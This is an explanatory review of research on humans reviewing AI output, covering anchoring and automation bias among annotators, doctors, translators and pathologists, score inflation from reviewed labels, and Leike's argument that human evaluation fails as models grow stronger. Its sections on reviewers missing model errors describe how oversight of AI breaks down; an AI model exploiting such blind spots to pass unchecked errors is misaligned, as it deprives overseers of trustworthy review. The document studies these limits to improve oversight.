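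Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, the university's own account, warns that physicians may spend longer editing drafts than they would writing replies, and leaves measuring the time to future work. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says physicians he works with report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that the benefit is substantial only if doctors edit less than 30% of a draft, and that writing from scratch may be quicker if they have to edit 75%. His estimates fit the eye doctors' times, but nobody has yet measured the break-even point.

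### Whether judging is more accurate

Touvron and colleagues suggest that people are "arguably" more consistent when comparing answers than when writing them. Experts in GDPval agreed with each other's grades 71% of the time, while clinicians' replies to the same message overlapped by only 0.24 on the Dartmouth score. But these figures measure different things. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, while two good replies to a patient may have hardly a sentence in common.

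The quality of the final answer matters more. In the cataract study, other doctors rated the answers without knowing how each had been produced, and judged the edited ones more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm than those written from scratch. They marked 14 of the written answers as harmful, compared with seven of the edited ones and five of those changed by instruction. The written answers averaged 90 characters, against 335 for the edited ones. One patient who asked about taking blood-pressure medicine on the day of surgery was told only to follow the doctor's instructions carefully. One doctor said she kept wondering "Am I forgetting something?" when writing.

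So a draft can supply what a hurried writer leaves out. But Sharma and colleagues didn't have anyone rate the drafts before the doctors saw them. Since the doctors left most of the drafts unchanged, much of the advantage may come from GPT-4o, and we can't tell from the study how much the doctors' judgment added.

A draft can also leave out the most important point. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that she might need to change her diet because of the medication. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer checking only for false statements might well have approved the draft. To notice the omission, the physician had to think about what could cause the nausea, which is much of the work of writing a reply. In the test data, 36% of clinicians' replies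 asked about symptoms, compared with 2% of drafts from models without special instructions or training.

An experiment with management consultants shows that AI help can make people faster but less accurate. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave the consultants a business problem that looked ordinary but that GPT-4 handled badly. According to Lijo's summary, consultants working alone took 38 minutes and got the right answer 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 took 31 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time, and those who also had a short introduction to prompting took 26 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Lijo calculates that the model was worth using only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in under about 48 minutes. This is indirect evidence about grading, because the consultants were solving a problem with an assistant, not just judging its answer.

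Lijo also gives a theoretical reason why better models may not lead to fewer mistakes. Suppose finding an error takes five minutes of checking on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours later. A reviewer who wants to minimise the total time should check until the chance that an error remains falls to about 0.85%. If 20% of drafts contain an error, that takes about 16 minutes per draft. If 2% do, it takes about four. In both cases 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, so the better model saves time without improving accuracy. Accuracy improves only when the model's error rate falls below 0.85%, at which point the reviewer should stop checking. This assumes the reviewer knows the error rate and checks accordingly. Real reviewers often approve errors they could have caught, including ones researchers planted.

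### Whether people can judge work beyond their own skill

The claim that judging an answer is easier than writing one matters most for overseeing very capable models. In his talk, Leike says that the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate stays roughly fixed while AI improves. He expects RLHF to start failing when models work on tasks harder than that. Until then, judging is useful as long as people can judge answers to harder tasks than they can write answers for.

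Research mathematics is a good test because proofs are hard to find and there is a fairly clear standard for whether one is right. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. Thirty mathematicians refereed the 39 resulting proofs, with two or three referees per proof. They passed at least one proof for seven of the ten problems, counting proofs that needed only minor corrections. One proof, on a problem about random processes, took a different route from the human solution and impressed the referees. So experts can recognise a good approach that the problem's setters didn't use, although this doesn't show that no expert could have found it.

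The referees also found that the proofs often covered routine steps in detail and rushed through the hardest ones. Some proofs justified a crucial claim by appealing to "standard arguments", or cited papers that didn't contain the result. Referees therefore had to work out for themselves whether the difficult step could be filled in, which may be close to proving it. First Proof's third round, in October 2026, accounted for this burden. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), an incorrect proof could score below zero, while a blank submission scored zero. GPT-6 Astra passed seven of the ten new problems, and a system called ProofCouncil passed nine.

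Experts do miss mistakes at this level. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes how OSVerify, an AI system for refereeing papers, checked eleven mathematics preprints that OpenAI had released and found a nontrivial mistake in every one. OpenAI's internal review had missed them all, but experts confirmed them once OSVerify had pointed them out. The main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected. This supports Leike's claim that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it, but it is also a reason not to trust a review that finds nothing.

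Tests on models suggest that judging an answer is easier than writing one, but that the advantage may shrink as models get stronger. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to hard mathematics problems, and they judged steps correctly more often than they had written correct steps. But *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger models make errors that are harder for other models to detect. If those errors are also harder for people to detect, a grader's record on last year's model will overstate how many errors she can catch in this year's stronger model, even before training on her grades has made its answers more convincing.

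## How a shown answer pulls the reviewer towards it

Seeing an answer can influence a reviewer even when she catches the error in it. Suppose a patient on warfarin describes a bruise that has been spreading since yesterday and asks how soon to see someone. From the question alone, the pharmacist would have written "today", but she is given a model's draft with the answer "within the week". She reads it closely, decides that a week is too long, and changes it to "in the next two days", which is worse advice than she would have given without the draft.

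The pull of a shown answer on a reviewer is an example of anchoring, in which a person's judgment moves towards a value or text they have already seen. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974. In their best-known demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, though the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

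Automation bias differs from anchoring in that it means accepting a machine's output with less checking than it needs, or ignoring evidence against it. A pharmacist with automation bias would skim the draft and send "within the week". Making her tick a box beside every sentence might prevent that, but it may not reduce anchoring, because the anchored pharmacist was already reading every sentence.

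The two are hard to tell apart in data, since both leave the final answer closer to the model's. The same thing happens when the model is right and the reviewer learns from it, which isn't a failing. To tell whether the pull was harmful, researchers need to know what people would have answered without seeing the model's answer, and which answer was better.

### Five annotators and two parsers

The experiment in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) supplies both. The task was grammatical analysis. For each word in a sentence, an annotator names the word it depends on and the type of relation. In "She needs help", for example, "help" depends on "needs" as its object. A program called a parser can do this automatically. Its accuracy is usually measured by the labelled attachment score, the percentage of words for which both the governing word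 and the relation match the gold labels.

Researchers commonly make gold labels by running a parser and having people correct its output. Berzak and colleagues compared this with having people annotate from scratch. Their five annotators were MIT students with a background in linguistics. They had trained for two months and then spent five months on a related project, in which each annotated about 800 sentences and reviewed about as many.

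The test used 360 sentences, or 6,979 words, from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, the team randomly assigned the five people to different jobs. One annotated it from scratch and another reviewed that work. Two more corrected parser output, one from the Turbo parser and the other from RBG. The fifth only judged the results at the end. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a program had produced the labels they were reviewing.

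The form also made it hard to approve labels by doing nothing. Each line ended with a # sign, and the reviewer had to either delete it to approve the word's labels or type a correction after it. Reviewers could still delete the signs without thinking, so this doesn't rule out automation bias, but it makes inattention a less likely explanation.

The process gave three sets of gold labels, and the parsers' scores depended heavily on which one the team used:

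| Gold labels | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Made by people from scratch, then reviewed | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Made by correcting Turbo's output | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| Made by correcting RBG's output | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The Turbo and RBG parsers are practically tied when scored against the human-made labels. Turbo gains almost seven points and leads RBG by more than four when the reference is a corrected version of Turbo's own output. About 39% of its apparent errors disappear because reviewers kept many labels that people working from scratch hadn't chosen.

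Turbo also gains two points on the labels made by correcting RBG's output, although the people correcting it had not seen Turbo's. The two parsers tend to label some things the same way, so when a reviewer keeps one parser's labels, the result also agrees more with the other's.

These scores don't show that the corrected labels were worse, because the parsers might have been right where the people were wrong. To check, the fifth annotator ranked the three versions wherever they differed, without knowing where each came from. The human-made choice of governing word ranked above the one in the corrected Turbo labels 64% of the time, and above the one in the corrected RBG labels 61% of the time.

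The difference came mainly from labels that only one parser had proposed and a reviewer had approved. The judges preferred the human-made label 74–85% of the time in those cases, but only 52–58% of the time when both parsers had proposed the same label. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest having people review the labels that several parsers agree on and annotate the rest from scratch.

The comparison isn't quite even, because two people worked on each human-made analysis but only one on each corrected parse. The second person was also reviewing a shown answer, so the human-made labels may be anchored to the first annotator's choices. Annotators can reasonably disagree about this kind of grammar. When two of them independently analysed the same newspaper sentences from scratch, they agreed on only 88% of words. Some of the parsers' "errors" were probably defensible analyses, which would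 explain why the judges' overall preference was clear but not overwhelming.

### Experiments that favoured correcting

The habit of correcting automatic labels owed much to an earlier experiment with the opposite result. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, 1993) describes the Penn Treebank, a collection of more than 4.5 million words with grammatical labels. At the start of the project, four annotators with graduate training in linguistics labelled the parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) in four texts by hand, then corrected a program's labels on four other texts.

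Correcting took 20 minutes per 1,000 words, compared with 44 minutes for annotating by hand. Annotators also disagreed on fewer words when correcting (4.1%, compared with 7.2%) and had a lower error rate (4.0%, compared with 5.4%).

The lower disagreement isn't good evidence of quality, because two people drawn to the same labels will agree more often whether or not the labels are right. The error rate is better evidence, but several details of the experiment favoured correcting. The annotators had practised correcting for 15 hours and labelling by hand for only six. They all did the hand labelling first, so they were more experienced by the time they corrected. The benchmark was also a revised version of labels from the Brown Corpus, an older collection used to train the program. Annotators who kept the program's labels may have matched the benchmark more often for that reason alone.

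A later experiment on Czech, reported in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023), is harder to dismiss. Four annotators analysed some texts from scratch and corrected a parser's output on others, and none of them saw the same text twice. The labelled attachment score was 95.0 for corrected texts and 94.5 for texts analysed from scratch, a difference small enough to be chance. Working from scratch took nearly 1.7 times as long as correcting.

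To make the gold labels, the people who wrote the annotation guidelines compared all four annotators' versions of each text, two corrected from the parser's output and two made from scratch, and resolved the differences. A parser error that both correctors kept would therefore usually be noticed, unless the two people working from scratch had made it as well. Mikulová and colleagues accept that the parser influenced the annotators, who agreed with each other more when correcting, but they found no loss of accuracy.

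The most likely reason is that their parser was better. It had scored about 91% on similar text in earlier tests, though somewhat less on the sentences in the experiment, whereas Turbo scored 82% on the learners' essays. A better parser makes fewer errors that reviewers could leave uncorrected. So anchoring may have affected reviewers in both experiments but done noticeable damage in only one.

### How reviewed labels inflate a model's score

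Even when reviewing produces good labels, developers can't safely use them to score the model that drafted them. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Reviewers see its answers, leave the correct ones alone and fix 60% of the wrong ones. The developer then treats the reviewed answers as gold labels and measures how often the model matches them.

| The model's answers | After review | Counted as |
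|---|---|---|
| 80 right | Unchanged | Right |
| 12 wrong | Fixed | Wrong |
| 8 wrong | Accepted | Right |

The measured accuracy is 88%, because the eight errors that the reviewers accepted have become the standard. If a is the model's true accuracy and f is the share of its errors that reviewers fix, then

measured accuracy = 1 − f(1 − a)

Turbo's rise from 82.29 to 89.16 corresponds to reviewers fixing about 61% of errors (f), almost the same share as in this example. If the reviewers in the example grew careless and fixed only 40% of errors, measured accuracy would rise to 92% with no change in the model.

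The reviewed labels in the example are 92% correct, which is much better than the model, but the developer can no longer use them as a fair test. They are least fair for comparing the model with others. Suppose a second model is right 85% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the first model's. It would match the 92 correct labels about 78 times. On the other eight questions, its correct answers would count as errors. Even if all its wrong answers there matched the wrong labels, it would score only about 79% and appear nine points worse than the first model, despite being better.

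This assumes that reviewers never change a correct answer to a wrong one. If they also did that to 10% of the correct answers, the first model would match 72 correct labels and eight incorrect ones, for a measured accuracy of 80%. The developer would get the right figure by luck, even though 16% of the labels were wrong.

### Suggestions from language models

People now use language models in the same arrangement, for tasks with far less settled answers than grammar. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) describes a preregistered experiment, one whose hypotheses and methods were recorded in advance, in which crowdworkers were asked to label what people had said in community conversations. The main material was 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination, with 20 possible labels such as "Getting back to normal". Five people labelled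 each excerpt. The total number of annotators is 410 in the preprint and 350 in the version published in July 2025.

Some annotators saw only the excerpt. Others also saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on an excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although part of the increase may come from an extra question asking how useful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions felt more confident in their answers and believed they understood the task better.

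Their labels also changed substantially. Without suggestions, the majority of five annotators chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. With suggestions, the majority chose 81–87%, depending on how the form presented them. The unassisted majority applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to four excerpts, while the majority who had seen a plain list of suggestions applied it to 19. That moved it from the rarest personal motive for vaccination to the joint second most common. A health department could draw quite different conclusions about its public from the two sets of results.

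The experiment also shows the scoring loop. Schroeder and colleagues measured GPT-4 with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model adds labels missing from the gold set or omits labels that are in it. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The two models also agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with unassisted people, so labels made with one model's help would probably inflate the other's score too, as happened with the parsers.

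Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. Each annotator's task included two easy comprehension questions, and annotators who saw suggested labels failed these no more often than those who didn't, and spent at least as long on the work. This looks more like anchoring than automation bias, although people can read an excerpt attentively and still give the suggested labels too little thought.

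Nor does the experiment show that the new labels were worse. There was no counterpart to Berzak's blind judges, and the unassisted annotators often disagreed with each other. If two of the five noticed a theme and three overlooked it, the majority vote dropped it, even if it belonged. Some of GPT-4's suggestions must have reminded people of things they had missed. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) reports a case of this from a project with more than 10,000 texts. A model correctly linked the Italian sentence "This doesn't look vegetarian!" to the label "vegetarian", which the human annotator had overlooked. (Annotators on that project judged each text before they saw the model's label, a precaution against anchoring.)

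A small study suggests that expertise doesn't protect people from the pull. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four specialists in international policy read transcripts of interviews about AI policy in India and labelled each paragraph with topics from a list of 20. Each specialist worked on one transcript alone and another with GPT-4's suggestions. They covered 96 words a minute alone and 225 with suggestions. Their agreement with GPT-4, corrected for chance, rose from 44% alone to 72% with suggestions. The specialists chose 44% of the topics GPT-4 had assigned when they worked alone and 71% when they saw its suggestions. GPT-4 had assigned 58% of the topics they chose alone and 80% of those they chose with suggestions.

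Agreement rose most where the model and an unaided specialist had disagreed most. On the two transcripts with the lowest unaided agreement, it rose from 29% to 71% and from 37% to 84%. On the other two, it rose only from 50% to 62% and from 60% to 69%. People may lean on a suggestion most when the right answer is least obvious. But there were only four transcripts, and different specialists worked on each one with and without help, so this pattern could easily be chance.

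Warning people about anchoring appears to do little to reduce it. Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, repeated the exercise with six analysts and a set of school improvement plans. Agreement with the model was 55% when the analysts worked alone, 73% when they saw its suggestions, and 71% when they also read an explanation of anchoring and instructions to be sceptical. The analysts worked fastest with the warning, but they all did that condition last, so practice may account for the speed.

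Models used as reviewers are also pulled towards an answer they are shown. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models grade an item when they can see an earlier verdict. On industry data with human gold labels, a wrong earlier label blocked 48% of error corrections and turned about 10% of correct judgments into wrong ones. Neither having the model reason step by step nor telling it to disregard the earlier verdict reduced the overall effect.

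### Drafted replies to patients

Anchoring is easy to count when reviewers assign labels, but much of what people review is prose. It is harder to detect there, because a reviewer can rewrite every sentence and still keep the draft's advice. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, looked for it in messages to simulated cancer patients. Six radiation oncologists at a Boston hospital first answered the patients' questions as they normally would, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they considered them fit to send. Each doctor handled 26 of the 100 cases in each stage.

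The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. The team also recorded which of ten kinds of content each reply included, such as telling the patient to come in urgently. The mix of content in the edited drafts was statistically indistinguishable from that in the unedited drafts and clearly different from that in the doctors' own replies. GPT-4's drafts contained more background explanation and more advice on managing symptoms at home than the doctors' own replies. They were less likely to include instructions to come in or the doctor's next steps.

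The doctors' agreement with each other on clinical content also rose from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. If they agree because they have all read the same draft, a second doctor's approval adds little to the first's, even though a hospital might welcome the consistency.

Some of the change was surely an improvement. A busy doctor who writes 34 words may be glad to send a fuller explanation without having to type it, as the eye doctors in the cataract study seem to have been. But the doctors thought that 7.1% of the drafts they assessed could cause severe harm if sent unedited, and that one draft could cause death, mostly because GPT-4 had misjudged how urgent the problem was. Advice about urgency can also look reasonable when it has been only half corrected, for example to "in the next two days".

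Chen and colleagues attribute the result to both automation bias and anchoring, but their design can't separate the two. Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* reports that 58% of the drafts were safe and usable without edits, so leaving a draft alone was often reasonable.

Doctors in ordinary practice are much more willing to ignore or discard a draft. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital who could start each reply from GPT-4's draft or from a blank page. They chose the blank page for 42% of 919 replies. Many who started from the draft then deleted nearly all of it, so only about a quarter of all replies kept a meaningful part of the suggested text. Oncologists started from the draft in 21% of their 70 replies. Using a draft saved no time overall, because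 the clinicians spent longer reading before they began to write.

Other hospitals have had similar experiences. *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers* reports that 27 clinicians used only 17.5% of 7,605 drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and finds that clinicians in real-world trials use few of the drafts and edit nearly all of those they use.

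These figures show that people don't automatically accept what they see, and that the Boston study, which required doctors to work from the draft, probably overstates how much drafts affect everyday messages. But they don't show that a draft stops influencing someone who deletes it. In the Dutch hospital, the draft appeared beside the patient's message, so clinicians who chose a blank page could already have read it. Their replies shared few words with the draft, with a median overlap score of 0.16 compared with 0.86 for replies that kept much of it. But a reply can give much the same advice in different words, as "come in on Thursday" and "we should see you this week" do. A proper test would compare these replies with ones from clinicians who never saw a draft.

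### When the pull helps

Whether anchoring does harm depends on how good the shown answer is compared with what the reviewer would have produced alone. Suppose a grader scores replies out of 100 and is typically off by 10 points. She sees a model's score first, and anchoring makes her settle halfway between that score and the one she would have given by herself. If her errors and the model's are unrelated, her typical error becomes

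½ × √(10² + s²)

where s is the model's typical error. If the model is also off by 10 points, she is now off by only about 7. If the model is off by 30, she is off by about 16. The break-even point is about 17, so even a model noticeably worse than she is would improve her scores. The advantage shrinks if she and the model tend to make the same mistakes.

In translation, a good starting text can improve the final result. Liu, Riley and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human-Only*, compared eleven ways of producing translations. Expert raters marked the errors in each, and lower scores are better. Professional translators working from scratch scored 3.79 from English to German and 2.05 from Chinese to English, while professionals editing the best machine translation scored 2.98 and 1.87. Based on industry norms, the team estimated that editing costs about 60% as much as translating from scratch.

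The human standard here is less reliable than it appears from those figures. An older set of professional English-to-German translations of the same texts scored 2.80, slightly better than the edited machine versions, while the older Chinese-to-English set scored a much worse 5.63. The choice of translators could therefore affect the scores as much as giving them a draft does.

The quality of the edited translations also reflected the quality of the drafts. When editors started from a mediocre machine translation into German, they cut its error score from 6.45 to 3.83, but the result was still worse than what they achieved from the better draft. The editors were more sceptical of machines than of people. In the German test, they changed 68% of passages in the best machine translation and only 35% of those in the new human translation, even though the machine translation had the better error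 score before editing (3.30 against 3.79). Liu and colleagues suggest that editors overlook errors in human writing because its patterns are familiar.

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference among people who mark errors in translations instead of fixing them. The raters, who were professional translators, received translations with some errors already marked and could delete, change or add marks. The earlier marks came from the same rater, another person or an automatic system, and the raters didn't know which. They deleted or changed 17–19% of their own earlier marks, 33–38% of another person's and about 52% of the automatic ones. They also added about two new marks for every automatic one. However, a few raters left many planted false marks in place.

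A high rate of changes doesn't rule out anchoring. Berzak's reviewers also changed about twice as many labels from Turbo as from a person, yet their corrected labels still favoured Turbo by seven points. The quality of the final marks is better evidence. Riley and colleagues compared the raters' work with a reference that people had made by reviewing human marks, without any automatic system. Raters who began with automatic marks generally came closer to this reference than raters who began with none, and took between 2% and 12% less time.

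Starting from a list of errors, even a short and unreliable one, seems to have helped the raters find the rest. If the automatic marks had mainly misled them, their work should have moved away from the human reference, and it did not. But these raters were professionals who regularly mark translation errors, and both automatic systems were reasonably good. Riley and colleagues warn that marks from a worse system might give raters no advantage over starting from scratch.

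## Why reviewers approve wrong answers

The anchored pharmacist at least replaced "within the week." On another day she might send the draft unchanged, and the patient with the spreading bruise would wait a week. Automation bias often leads reviewers to approve a wrong answer as it stands, even when they aren't especially careless.

### How approval comes to replace checking

A reviewer who reads a draft before forming her own view may only check whether anything looks wrong. Suppose a patient on warfarin asks about a spreading bruise, and the draft says to get it checked "within the week." She may approve the reply because that is an ordinary thing to tell a patient. If she had started from the question alone, she would have had to work out how urgent a spreading bruise is for someone on warfarin.

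A reviewer can read a draft in 20 seconds, but checking it against a reference may take several minutes, and most of the time she would learn only that the draft was fine. The form she works in probably makes approval easier too, since sending the draft takes one click, while rejecting it means writing a replacement.

A reviewer may also rely on the model's record. If its last 50 replies about blood thinners were good, she has a decent reason to expect the next one to be good, and she may approve it without checking. This is often sensible, but her approval then adds little to what the record already suggested.

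*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar account from survey research, where one coder often checks how another has classified people's answers. Coders who check tend to save mental effort, rely on rules of thumb, and let their liking for a source override their reasoning. They also expect a system to follow some logic, so they may assume there was a reason for an odd figure.

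Some reviewers do look at the evidence and approve the error anyway. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, cite earlier experiments in which people viewed everything they needed to catch a machine's mistake and still followed it, which researchers call looking but not seeing. A log showing that the pharmacist opened the drug reference would therefore be weak evidence that she had checked the draft.

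### Wrong advice and missing alarms

Prescribing software can mislead a doctor by warning against a drug that is perfectly safe, so that she leaves it out. It can also fail to warn about ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin, so that she takes the silence as clearance and prescribes both. Psychologists call obeying the false warning a commission error, and overlooking the danger because no alarm sounded an omission error. (Omission here means a person's failure to act, not something missing from an answer.)

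Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for six others.

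Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed 2.44. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

Even so, the aid improved the students' overall performance, from about 84 correct responses to 89. They underrated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%, so the result is hard to attribute to overconfidence in it. They still relied on it to detect events, perhaps because the joystick kept them busy.

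Lyell and colleagues tested people who had fewer tasks to handle at once. They asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of training to prescribe drugs for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. Some lists came with no automatic checking, some with correct alerts, and some with a system that missed the dangerous drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one. The researchers warned the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and told them always to check alerts against a drug reference built into the software.

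| Prescribing software | Missed the dangerous drug | Left out the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49% | 7% |
| Correct alerts | 8% | 5% |
| No alert for the danger, false alarm for the safe drug | 78% | 64% |

Unaided students let through 49% of the dangerous prescriptions, so automation bias accounts only for the rise from 49% to 78%. Interrupting the students or giving them longer lists made no clear difference.

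The same figures imply that even a mediocre system would help. If it flagged more than about 41% of the dangerous drugs, students would miss fewer of them overall than they did alone. This estimate ignores false alarms and assumes that students would rely on a poor system as much as on a good one. Even so, a hospital could install such software, see fewer bad prescriptions, and have doctors who were worse than before at catching what the software missed.

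The effect is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*. That is a problem for Leike's proposal to have a second model point out possible bugs in the first one's work. If the second model finds nothing, a reviewer may check less thoroughly than she would have without it.

### What 2,784 reviewers caught and missed

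The task in *Bias in the Loop* is closer to checking a language model's output than pressing buttons or prescribing drugs is. Companies report their greenhouse gas emissions in tables with many different layouts, and Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States to check one figure from each of ten such tables. The workers typically saw the table and a sentence giving a company's emissions for 2020 "according to the AI", then had to say whether the figure was correct.

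The researchers, not an AI, chose the figures so they could control the errors, which they modelled on mistakes real language models had made on similar tables. All the reviewers saw the same three tables first. The three figures were all right for half of the reviewers and all wrong for the other half. The scores cover only the other seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

Reviewers caught 82% of digit errors and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, even though those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. Reviewers can catch a digit error by comparing two numbers, but the numbers still match when a figure is in the table under the right year and covers the wrong thing.

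We can't tell how much of this was automation bias. Every reviewer saw a suggested figure, so nobody knows how many would have found the right one alone. Some of the results suggest that people didn't understand the task well enough, rather than that they weren't trying. They spent about as long on tables they got wrong as on those they got right, 55 seconds on average. Half of them had the chance of a bonus of 75 pence, on top of a fee of £1.95, if they finished among the most accurate 10%, and it had no clear effect on their accuracy. (It was also a small prize that most people couldn't win.)

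Beck and colleagues also varied the work involved in objecting. Some reviewers only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while others also had to enter the correct one. Those who had to enter it marked fewer figures as incorrect, so they accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones. They were slightly more accurate in the raw comparison, at 68% against 66%, but this difference disappeared after adjustment for age, attitudes and other factors.

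The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to object to suggestions, right or wrong. Some may also have found, while searching for the correct value, that the suggested one was right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, cites this experiment as evidence that people correct fewer wrong suggestions when correcting takes effort. That is true, but the report omits that the same people also rejected fewer right suggestions. For the warfarin reply, this would still be a bad trade, because rejecting a good draft takes a few minutes, while approving a bad one could cause serious bleeding.

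Attitudes to AI made a clearer difference. About 1,200 of the reviewers had answered six questions about AI and automation at least a week earlier, in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate, although the sceptics rejected more correct ones. The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for demographics and time spent, but they couldn't assign people their attitudes, so something else that goes with scepticism might be responsible. Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers probably like AI more than most people do, and may therefore overlook errors when they evaluate their own systems. This concern is plausible but untested, since AI researchers also know far more than crowdworkers about how models fail.

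Reviewers who saw three wrong figures at the start were not noticeably more careful with the remaining seven, and those who saw three right ones were not more trusting. This is surprising, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which people's first experiences with a system strongly affected how they used it later. Three tables may be too few to build or destroy trust. Errors were also common in everyone's remaining tables, which could have outweighed the first impression.

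### Doctors who sent the wrong drafts

Knowing the subject helps reviewers less than one might hope. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, in which 20 primary care physicians each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. They could edit the replies before "sending" them.

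Four drafts contained errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One got the name of a medication wrong, and another gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

Each error got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and the one about the child got past 15. On average, a physician missed two-thirds of the wrong drafts, and only one corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

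Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the drafts containing errors unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft and left the error in it. A hospital that took edits as proof of careful review would have trusted these replies.

The simulation had no group of physicians writing replies from scratch, so we shouldn't attribute the whole two-thirds to the drafts. Some physicians would surely have given outdated vaccine advice without a draft, and some might have misjudged the child's symptoms. In the prescribing experiment, medical students working on their own missed 49% of dangerous drugs. Two of the four errors were also failures to raise an urgent possibility, and missing content is especially hard to notice.

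Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* makes the broader claim that people are least likely to catch errors in a system that has generally been reliable. Other experiments offer loose support. The crowdworkers accepted about a third of the wrong figures, averaged over the four kinds of error, when more than half of the scored figures were wrong. The physicians missed two-thirds of the errors when four of 18 drafts were wrong. Anthropic's testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands when each session contained just one. But the people and tasks differed so much that the rarity of errors may have little to do with how many were missed.

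Clinicians use so few of the drafts in ordinary practice that it is probably less alarming than the simulation. But they may misjudge how much the drafts help. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that many clinicians felt less burdened even though measurements of time saved were inconsistent.

### Pathologists who gave up correct answers

Researchers can separate bias from ignorance by recording each person's answer before showing them the machine's. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues did this in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) with 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of cells in a tissue image that were tumour cells. Laboratories need this estimate because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour.

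The experts judged 20 images alone, then judged them again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside each one. In each round, they judged half of the images under a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working image-analysis program, very accurate on about half of the images and noticeably wrong on the rest.

An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one common kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert switched sides and agreed with the AI. The switch corrected a wrong answer in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in the other 38. Rosbach and colleagues count those 38 as automation bias, a rate of about 7%, which is similar to the 6–11% in older medical studies.

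The 7% isn't directly comparable with the physicians' two-thirds because the two figures have different denominators. The 560 estimates include all those where the AI was right, and all those where the expert was wrong to begin with and so had no correct answer to give up. The rate must be higher than 7% among the cases where the expert started out right and the AI was wrong.

But the AI may not have caused all 38 switches. An expert who puts an image at 23% one day could easily put it at 27% two weeks later. No group repeated the task without the AI, so we don't know how often experts would have switched anyway.

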